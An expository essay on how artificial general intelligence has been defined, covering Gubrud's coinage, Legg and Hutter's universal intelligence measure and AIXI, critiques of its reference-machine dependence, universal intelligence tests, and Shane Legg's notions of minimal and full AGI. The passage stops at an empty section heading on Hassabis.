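# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence, and Whether "General" Must Mean Humanlike

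## What the term means and where its definitions part

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose intelligence is broad rather than confined to set tasks. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, have made building it their stated goal. Researchers disagree on how broad and how capable the intelligence must be, and on whom to compare it with, so the same machine can be an AGI under one definition and fall well short under another. Much of the disagreement is over whether a machine must think like a person or only do as much as a person can. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), differ on how much of the human mind the definition should include.

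### Two origins

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written at the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is mainly about how self-replicating factories could destabilise a military confrontation between well-matched powers, but Gubrud discusses AI near the end. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He wrote that designers could model such systems on the brain but did not have to, and that the systems needed neither consciousness nor any other competence irrelevant to the job. He cared whether they could replace people in work ranging from running a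 mine to planning a battle.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compare nine definitions in the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). They group Gubrud's with analogies to the human brain and interpret it as partly a claim about how the machine works. Gubrud's phrase about complexity supports this reading, but the rest of the passage does not, and Gubrud expected AI systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

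The term caught on through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Legg, neither of whom knew of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI "in 2002 or so" under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. That may well be right, since Goertzel's dates are loose. He says the book appeared in 2005, but it came out in November 2006, as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

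Goertzel had considered "strong AI", the phrase the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. But it implied that everyone else's work was weak, which seemed an unfair description of programs like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Philosophers also used the term already, for a claim John Searle discussed, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

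Researchers popularized the term "AGI" partly in reaction to the chess computer Deep Blue. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to researchers who felt that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Pennachin and Goertzel called the single-task work "narrow AI" in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Joanna Bryson, who was then doing AI research, told Scientific American that she heard the new label as a pejorative, and that much of the supposedly narrow work later helped the whole field advance.

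The two sources of the term already differed over how humanlike an AGI must be. Gubrud had left consciousness out as irrelevant, but Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that solves complex problems in many domains and also controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions".

### Notions that people run together

*Human-level* means performing as well as people do, by whatever internal means. *Humanlike* means resembling people in how a machine thinks, learns or behaves. Deep Blue played chess better than humans by searching millions of positions a second, which no person can do. Pennachin and Goertzel note that people would fail a test of imitating a pocket calculator because they would take too long to answer, but few would conclude from this that people lack intelligence.

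Machines can also resemble people in different ways. The computer scientist Pei Wang has sorted working definitions of AI by the aspect of human intelligence each focuses on. According to SciPod's summary of his article, "Structure AI" aims to simulate the brain faithfully, "Behavior AI" concerns outward conduct, "Capability AI" concerns the problems a system can solve, and "Function AI" concerns abstract functions such as reasoning, planning and learning. A machine might match people in only one of these respects. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang prefers to define intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which does not mention people.

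Capability is what a system can do, and process is how it does it. This distinction overlaps with the question of whether AGI must be humanlike, but it is broader. A definition that required consciousness would be about process, yet a conscious machine might be quite unlike a human being. Morris and colleagues hold that any definition of AGI should concern only capabilities, so a machine need not think or understand as people do, or feel anything. Their reason is largely practical, since testers can observe what a machine does, but scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether it is conscious. Burnell and colleagues follow the same rule.

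No test covers every task, so the process a system uses can be evidence about its capability, even for someone who leaves process out of the definition. Suppose two systems get the same mark in an algebra exam, one because its training data contained the questions and the other because it can do algebra. The second will do better on the next exam, and a tester who knew how each had reached its answers could have predicted this. Morris and colleagues allow that measures of process may become relevant to future definitions as techniques for inspecting the inside of AI models improve.

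Definitions also differ on whether having many skills is enough or a system must be able to learn new ones. *Generality* is the range of tasks or environments in which a system succeeds, and a wide range can come from what its builders put into it or from what it learns. The General Problem Solver, an early program that broke goals into successively smaller subgoals, solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. Pennachin and Goertzel deny that these were really general problems, because solving them involved no learning, which they consider essential to any intelligent system. The roboticist Murray Shanahan, whose definition is one of the nine Morris and colleagues include, likewise wanted a machine that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

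The choice between defining AGI by skills and defining it by learning became more practical with language models, which rate highly on skills but not on learning. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* reported that they could solve more problems than most researchers had expected, but that their knowledge stopped growing once training ended. They failed what Goertzel calls the "robot college student test" because they could not be put through college.

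Finally, "as good as a human" could refer to a typical person, an expert, or humanity as a whole, and the choice can greatly change a machine's ranking. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so the standard for writing English is set by fluent, literate English speakers. Burnell and colleagues would instead use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A machine that translates Hungarian better than half of the people who can translate it would be at the median among those people. But in a sample of 1,000 adults, ten of whom can translate Hungarian, it would beat five of the ten and all 990 others, placing it above 99.5 per cent of the sample.

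Matching humanity as a whole is an even stricter standard, because a machine would have to equal the best person at every task, which no single person can do. A machine that scored in the 99th percentile on every ability would still fall short. Burnell and colleagues also caution that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of what people can do.

Common definitions of AGI also dropped physical tasks, Mitchell says, when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

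### What a test can settle

One way to end such arguments is to adopt an *operational definition*, which specifies what to measure and what result counts. IQ is a familiar example. Examiners with different theories of intelligence can still agree on a person's IQ because they all ask a fixed set of questions under fixed conditions, compare the score with those of other people of the same age, and convert it to a scale on which the average is 100.

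Whether an IQ score measures intelligence is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. The case for IQ rests on the well-established finding that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this pattern to a single "g factor", or general intelligence, and Goertzel counted the similarity to that phrase among the merits of the term "AGI". Others doubt that IQ tests measure intelligence. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that such tests reflect the cultural values and conditions of their time. Teenagers now pass calculus courses that almost no one could have passed a few centuries ago, but he does not infer that they are more intelligent than their ancestors, because they have inherited more knowledge and spend their time on different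 things.

Test scores are harder to interpret when the test-taker is a machine. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction: What Is the Matter Here?*, describe a proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato to evaluate AGI systems with intelligence tests designed for people, on the grounds that these tests already aim at general ability. But the pattern that supports inferring a person's other abilities from a handful of puzzles was found in people. Mitchell warns that a machine with a given score on the bar exam or a similar test may be unable to do what a human with that score could do. Burnell and colleagues give two possible reasons. The questions may not isolate the ability they are meant to measure, or the system may have encountered them before.

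An operational definition of AGI is easy to make precise, but it can still fail to capture the concept. Some experts have suggested that a machine might be an AGI when it can go on the internet and work out how to make a million dollars. The result would be easy to check, but Mitchell, quoted in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), calls this a misguided definition of human-level intelligence. Wang's criteria for a good working definition help to show how a definition can be both clear and misguided. He asks that it draw a sharp boundary, as the million-dollar test does, but also that it stay close to common usage, be simple and be fruitful for research.

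### Four imagined machines

Real systems are hard to use for checking a definition of AGI against common usage, because people disagree about what those systems can do. This report therefore tests every definition on four imagined machines. Their abilities are stipulated, so any disagreement is about whether the term applies to them.

1. The *imitator* passes for human in conversation but cannot learn anything new.
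2. The *nonhuman learner* masters unfamiliar environments but cannot hold a human conversation.
3. The *collection* is a set of thousands of narrow programs that together cover all paid work.
4. The *emulation* is an exact copy of an average adult's brain, running on a computer.

The imitator behaves like a human but may not be humanlike in any other way. The example depends on the conversation staying ordinary, because a judge who spent an hour trying to teach the imitator a card game would probably realise it wasn't human.

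Some researchers have already considered nonhuman intelligence. Wang and Goertzel mention work by Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck, who compare octopuses' capabilities with people's and think the most feasible route to human-level intelligence may be through explicitly nonhuman kinds. Wang and Goertzel also cite Marcus Hutter's theory of ideal rational behaviour, which leaves aside "the messy details of the human mind".

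In this example, a collection of special-purpose programs does every existing job as well as a competent worker, but it can't do a new job until somebody writes another program. According to Wang and Goertzel, most AGI researchers believe that bundling special-purpose systems together will not produce a general-purpose one. That belief is about what engineers can build, however, and the example assumes they have already built the collection. The remaining question is whether a system that can do every existing job but can't learn new ones should be called AGI.

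The emulation is the only one of the four that shares the brain's inner workings. Anyone who denies that it is generally intelligent must either deny that the average adult is, require more than the average adult can do, or hold that moving to a computer loses something. Gubrud observed that a machine which merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, since it would not tire and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. The emulation here is therefore a single copy that runs at the speed of a living brain and gets tired when a person would.

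Under Gubrud's own definition, the emulation qualifies. It equals a brain in complexity and speed because it copies one, and it can learn skills it lacks at first, such as flying an aeroplane. The collection can replace people throughout industry, which was the point Gubrud cared about most, but it does not meet his definition as worded because it does not acquire general knowledge. The imitator fails for the same reason. The nonhuman learner is harder to classify. It could presumably learn to run a mine's machinery but could not discuss a problem with the miners, and the phrase "essentially any" operation is too vague to determine how much that matters.

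## Intelligence measured without reference to humans: Legg and Hutter's definition

Gubrud had human jobs in mind, so his definition left it unclear whether the nonhuman learner would qualify. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter proposed a definition with no human standard. They wanted one scale that could rank people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. A relative score like IQ would not work, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would change whenever technology improved.

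### From seventy definitions to one

According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. They started from ten by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described intelligence as "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", and Robert Sternberg as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. In each definition, an individual deals with something outside itself. The individual can succeed or fail, which implies a goal, and it has to learn, which implies that it does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

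Other psychologists define intelligence by listing capacities, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they allow that quite different capacities, including some that people lack, could produce the same effect. A machine therefore need not be humanlike to score well, even though all ten of the definitions they started from were about human beings.

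### Agent, environment and reward

In the formal version, an agent, π, and an environment, μ, take turns. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. An agent is any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for its next action, and an environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't depend on how either works inside, so a person pressing keys on a keyboard could be the agent.

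One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

The definition uses reward because a tester cannot explain a goal to a dog, or to a program that has no language, but can reward it for the right behaviour, as psychologists who study animals do. Legg and Hutter acknowledge the drawback that a subject may do badly either because it could not solve the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

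Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 on every turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36, but by 1,000 turns the second is ahead. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone would have to choose the rate, and each choice would give a different definition. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

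The "wide range" is every computable environment of this kind, meaning every one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such an environment can still involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. Legg and Hutter answer the objection that the real world may not be computable by arguing that a computer could, in principle, simulate every law of standard physics.

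### Why simpler environments weigh more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so a measure cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. If preferring simple hypotheses is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents that do it.

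Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using *Kolmogorov complexity*, K. The complexity of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion random digits almost always has high complexity, because there is usually no way to print it with a program much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

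Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K(μ)). The halving has a natural reading: someone who typed bits at random would hit on a particular program of K bits with exactly this probability. Multiplying each expected reward by its weight and adding up the results gives the *universal intelligence* of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π)

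Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum over all computable environments μ with bounded reward. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns averages that weight all problems equally, does not apply.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by how complex it is to describe, not by how hard it is to do well in, because Occam's razor is about models of the world. An extremely complex environment could still be very easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

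*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. The formula works mathematically without the razor, because the sum needs only weights that shrink fast enough to give a finite total, and countless schemes would do that. Without the razor, though, the formula loses the reason for preferring these weights to others.

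### Two agents in two environments

Suppose there were only two environments, X with a complexity of 3 bits and Y with a complexity of 10. Their weights are 2^(−3), or 1/8, and 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, and Agent B's is 0.2 in X and 1.0 in Y. A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024, which is about 0.113, and B scores 0.2/8 + 1.0/1,024, about 0.026. A scores higher, although B's total unweighted reward is greater, because B does best in Y, which has only 1/128 the weight of X.

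Now let the complexities change places, as they might on another reference machine. B wins by almost ten to one.

| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Υ if X has 3 bits and Y has 10 | Υ if X has 10 bits and Y has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.026 | 0.125 |

The full measure sums over infinitely many environments, so nobody could calculate it this way. Two environments would determine the ranking only if together they had most of the weight.

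A well-known theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can affect complexity, but the example shows that the weights in Υ can still change greatly. One universal computer can always imitate another if it has the right program, so changing the reference machine never adds more to a complexity than the length of that program. For a string millions of bits long, the difference is negligible. In the formula for Υ, however, every one-bit change in complexity doubles or halves a weight, and the environments with the most weight have the shortest programs, where a few bits matter most. The swap in the table shifts the complexities by only seven bits, but this multiplies one weight by 128 and divides the other by 128.

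### AIXI and the ranking of agents

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described in 2000. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments it might be in. It weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, works through the possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general, and even if K were known, the calculation would take far too long.

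Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. AIXI was therefore almost bound to rank first, so its rank is not evidence that Υ measures the right thing.

The lower part of the scale is a better check. An agent that acts at random scores low, as it should. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it is useless outside chess, and chess has a small weight because it is complex. A crude learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. A learner that also remembers its previous action does better still, for instance in an environment that rewards the agent only when it alternates between "up" and "down". This ranking matches the intuition that general ability should count for more than excellence at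 one task.

Legg and Hutter do not know how people would rank on their measure. A person should manage the simplest environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might rank close behind people, or even ahead of them.

The nonhuman learner therefore has the best claim to a high score among the four imagined machines. The imitator and the collection have the same weaknesses as Deep Blue. Holding a conversation and doing a job are complex environments with tiny weights, and neither machine could learn a simple new pattern that its builders had not provided for. The emulation would get the same score as an average adult, but nobody knows what that score is. Knowing it would not show whether the emulation is an AGI, because Υ is a continuous scale with no threshold for AGI.

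The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and concluded that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. The same objection can also be raised against Legg and Hutter's definition, which ignores how an agent gets its score. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for a version of the measure with discounted rewards, a long enough table of AIXI's early moves can come as close as one likes to the top score. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this consequence. They want a machine that succeeds across a huge range of environments, and do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

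The other objection comes from Wang's definition, which makes limited resources part of intelligence. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so by Wang's standard it would not be intelligent at all. *On the universal definition of intelligence* presents Wang as following Legg and Hutter, but they quote his definition from a 1995 report and reject it. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Efficiency in using data does affect Υ, because a slow learner misses rewards. François Chollet later objected, however, that high skill need not reflect efficient learning.

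### Whether an uncomputable definition is any use

Since K cannot be computed in general, neither can Υ. Legg and Hutter still defend Υ as a definition of intelligence, which they distinguish from a test, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. They cannot check for every possible regularity, so in practice they check for many. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular list of checks, someone could have constructed a regular sequence that passed them all. The million-dollar test has this weakness, and Legg and Hutter avoid it by defining the concept first and leaving the measurement for later.

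The reply works as far as computability goes. Leonid Levin's complexity measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length and can be computed, could replace K. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, calls Legg and Hutter's measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces its infinite sum with a finite list of tasks weighted by difficulty. Someone then has to choose the tasks and weights, a choice the original definition was largely meant to remove.

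### The choice of reference machine

In 2007, Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of reference machine could still change the relative scores of two agents, although they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large, and described their results as "entirely negative".

Their simplest construction is an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and any other leads to 0 forever. They then choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total. An agent scores above 0.999 if it happens to begin with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't, whatever else it can do. Even AIXI may score below 0.001 if it was built for a different reference machine.

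A second construction changes AIXI's initial beliefs. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitable reference machine, this trap has a very short program, and an AIXI built on that machine initially considers the trap very likely. It keeps to the policy unless the expected reward falls almost to zero. While it does so, it observes exactly what it would without the trap, so it never gets evidence that the danger is unreal. Leike and Hutter call such an AIXI dogmatic. Measured on an ordinary machine, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which the policy scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure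 is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that these rigged reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural machine and so rule them out. Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they imitate one another, and proved that the stable ranking he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require that the reference machine and some standard machine imitate each other with short programs, but the result would depend on the choice of standard. The requirement may also fail to exclude many rigged machines. By the bounds that Leike and Hutter give, a rigged machine can imitate the standard one using about ten extra bits, if the threshold for abandoning the policy is a reward of one in a thousand. In the other direction, the extra bits include a description of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

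Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had offered another defence. They expected very powerful agents to do well on any reference machine, provided that the agents could practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would help an agent that wrongly guessed the first action in the heaven-or-hell environment. It would presumably do little for a dogmatic AIXI, which would avoid experimenting in practice just as it does in the test. Researchers can overcome the dogmatism by making the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent periodically picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts as if it were true. This improves the agent, but its score still depends on the reference machine. Exploration can also be dangerous, and one exploring agent that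 Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Their results show what can happen on some machines, but an ordinary machine might still rank ordinary agents sensibly. The claim that the measure is objective and independent of any culture or species fails, however, because somebody must choose the machine and the mathematics does not determine which one. Legg and Veness describe how this choice affects the measure. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A very simple machine would favour small abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. A more elaborate one could resemble the real world, weighting each kind of problem by how often it comes up. That would probably be the most useful version,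 but the weights would depend on whose life the designer has in mind, since different species and different people meet different problems.

### Whether reward can stand for every goal

Legg and Hutter think that with a little imagination one can express any game, problem or test in terms of reward. They concede that rewards do not come from the universe and that people's rewards, such as pain and its absence, arise inside them. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. They kept the goal system out of the agent because an agent in control of its own reward could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

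Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't take account of an agent's own goals. Sternberg's definition, one of the original ten, was about achieving what a person wants, and he stressed that people want different things, such as good grades or a career in music or basketball. In the formula, every agent has the same aim, to collect reward, and reward is a single number that has to reflect how much of one good makes up for the lack of another. A clever person who found the test boring and pressed buttons to see what happened would get a low score. Leike and Hutter describe the extreme case, an agent that plans exactly as AIXI does but tries to get as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest score of all, though they note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high.

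Legg and Hutter hold that intelligence with no goal behind it would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This argument covers an agent that has no goals, but the reward-minimiser does have one, and an observer could see its ability from how skilfully it avoids reward. Υ therefore measures the ability to achieve goals only in agents that adopt the goals they are given. It is reasonable to assume that a machine trained to seek reward does so, but less safe to assume it of animals and people, whom the scale was also meant to cover.

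### Tests for any kind of agent

The earliest test in this tradition, the C-test, predates the formula. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published it in 1998. The subject completes letter sequences whose difficulty is set by Levin's version of complexity. One easy item is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. People have taken the test, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter object that the test is passive because the subject predicts what comes next but never acts, so it cannot show whether the subject explores well.

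Legg and Veness built an interactive test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, and avoided computing K by generating programs at random, bit by bit, and using each as an environment. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, in proportion to their weights, so a plain average over the sample can replace the weighted sum. Their reference machine is a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for randomness. They discard programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and they make half the programs reverse their rewards so an agent acting at random scores zero.

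They ran the test on six kinds of agent, mostly with 10,000 sampled programs each. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as expected, from random action at the bottom, through increasingly refined learning algorithms, to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, at the top. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its advantage, apparently because its complicated model of the world takes a long time to learn. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape did not meaningfully change the ranking.

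This is encouraging, but the evidence is narrow. Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it agreed with their own expectations about which agents were more intelligent, and all the agents were programs. They also acknowledge that they used only one reference machine, with minor variations, so the result does not show how the test would perform with a very different machine. They are somewhat hopeful because it was the first machine they tried.

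In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a more ambitious test, meant for any agent, biological or artificial, even extraterrestrial. They intended it to be an "anytime" test, which *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) explains as one that quickly gives a rough estimate of a subject's level and refines it for as long as the examiner lets the test run. They proposed it partly because IQ tests had failed on machines. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), Sanghi and Dowe showed in 2003 that simple programs could get IQ scores similar to a person's.

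Legg and Veness report that in an early trial of a related test on both people and programs, people did no better than Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. The result could mean that people are less generally intelligent than they think, but Legg and Veness suspect a flaw in the test. Its environments had only three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and an algorithm is better suited than a person to keeping track of such patterns. Their explanation is plausible, but it shows how hard it is to do without a human standard, because they doubted a supposedly universal test when it put people level with a simple program.

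### Recent uses of the measure

Work since 2025 has mostly adapted the measure or used it as a theoretical ideal. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence in terms of generating new entities from given ones. It derives Legg and Hutter's definition as the special case where the entities are sequences of behaviour and reward measures how close they come to the best possible. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revives the C-test with language models as its point of reference.

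*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the measure to ground its discussion of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The report says that its use of the measure is "not literal". AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which real systems can only approach. The report adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method together, not with a finished model.

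Genewein and colleagues define AGI relative to humans, as Legg had by then come to do, and set the threshold at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Υ has no such threshold. They also concede that the class of all computable tasks may be too broad for comparing machines with people, and that one could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. It would also make human interests part of the measure, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid in 2007.

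## Legg and Hassabis on how human general intelligence must be

By 2023 Legg had stopped trying to keep human interests out of the measure. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the choice of reference machine was still an unresolved part of universal intelligence. He now thought the most natural way to settle it was to use human intelligence in a human-like environment. Hassabis also came to a human standard, but he started from the brain. He counts a machine as an AGI only if it has all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind.

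No first-hand account of Legg and Hassabis arguing over the definition has been found. The most likely source is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. A summary of its early chapters on the blog tianpan.co (2026) contrasts Hassabis's background in neuroscience with Legg's in mathematical theory, but describes no quarrel over what AGI means. The contrast between their views is therefore based on what each has told other people on separate occasions.

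### Legg's human reference point

Legg gave Patel several reasons for choosing humans as the reference point. People are familiar with human intelligence because they have it and deal every day with others who do. They also know that it is possible and that it has changed the world. A machine that matched it could do the cognitive work in the economy, and its arrival would matter to philosophy and history. None of these reasons comes from the mathematics, and Legg did not claim otherwise. They explain why people would be interested in this kind of intelligence, and someone with other interests could choose a different reference point without being mistaken.

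Modelling the reference machine on human life would only change the weights in the formula. The formula would still add up the results, so an agent could make up for hopeless conversation by doing very well at something else. Legg's later definition of AGI does not allow this. He told Patel that an AGI is a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and that he would have to make sure it "didn't have a gap". The nonhuman learner had the best claim to a high score for universal intelligence, but it is not an AGI by this definition because it can't hold a conversation, which almost everybody can do.

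Legg described a test for such gaps most fully to the mathematician Hannah Fry, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Testers first give the machine a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how people typically perform. A machine that falls short on any of them fails. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for another cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. The team may look inside the system and try whatever it likes. If the team finds such a task, the machine is not an AGI; otherwise, Legg would call it an AGI for most practical purposes.

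He expects that a person could teach a generally capable system a card game they had just made up. The imitator would fail because it cannot learn, and the collection would fail because nobody has written a program for the game.

Legg and Hutter noticed in 2007 that fixed lists of checks have a weakness, because developers can train a system on published tasks. The search for failures addresses this, since it is harder to train a system on tasks nobody has thought of yet. But the verdict depends on how clever and patient the team is, and a later team could overturn it by finding a single failure. Legg accepts that a machine might pass despite a gap nobody has found.

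The word "typically" can also make the test much harder than it sounds, if it means that the machine must equal the median person at every task. About half of all people reach the median at any one task. If there were 20 tasks, and skill at each were independent of skill at the others, only about one person in a million (1 in 2^20) would reach the median at all of them. Skills tend to go together, so the real proportion would be higher, but with thousands of tasks hardly anyone would pass. The emulation, which copies an average adult, would almost certainly fail.

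Legg seems to have an easier test in mind, since he talks of basic things that almost anybody could be expected to do. The emulation would come much closer to passing that test, though even an ordinary adult might fail at least one of several thousand tasks.

### Minimal and full AGI

By his December 2025 interview with Fry, Legg sometimes called this standard "minimal AGI". He said that a machine could meet a lower standard and still fail at things we would expect people to be able to do, and that many people would fail a much higher one, although people are the usual example of general intelligence.

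Legg uses "full AGI" for a machine that can do everything human cognition can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He distinguishes it from a machine with typical human abilities because building that machine would not show that its builders understood what exceptional abilities require. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond full AGI, and Legg admits that every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems.

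Legg judged that the systems of December 2025 fell short of even the minimum for AGI. They could speak roughly 150 languages and had information about the suburb of a small New Zealand town where he grew up. But they were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as anyone starting a job has to do. Given a picture of a red car and a blue car, they might misjudge which was bigger because they did not allow for distance. They also had trouble counting the lines that met at one point of a diagram.

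In 2023, Legg's main examples of weaknesses had been streaming video and episodic memory, which lets a person remember tomorrow something they heard once today. In both interviews, he expected researchers to overcome the weaknesses he described. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

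Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, has accused Legg of lowering the bar for AGI. Legg's interviews from 2023 and 2025 do not show this. In 2025 he used "minimal AGI" for what he had called AGI in 2023, and he defined it in almost the same way. He had not set a higher bar in 2007 either, because universal intelligence has no threshold.

The charge is stronger as a complaint about the name. Legg told Fry that when he proposed "AGI" he was thinking of a field of study, one pursuing the old dream of a machine that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics. Other people then began asking when AGI would arrive, so the term came to mean a kind of machine and needed a definition. He wonders whether he should have supplied one at the start. Someone who took the term to mean the whole dream could fairly object to calling a machine with no exceptional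 abilities an AGI, even a "minimal" one.

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, sets a looser standard than the test he described to Fry. The paper's threshold covers only most cognitive tasks, whereas a single failure disqualifies a machine in that test.

### Hassabis and the brain

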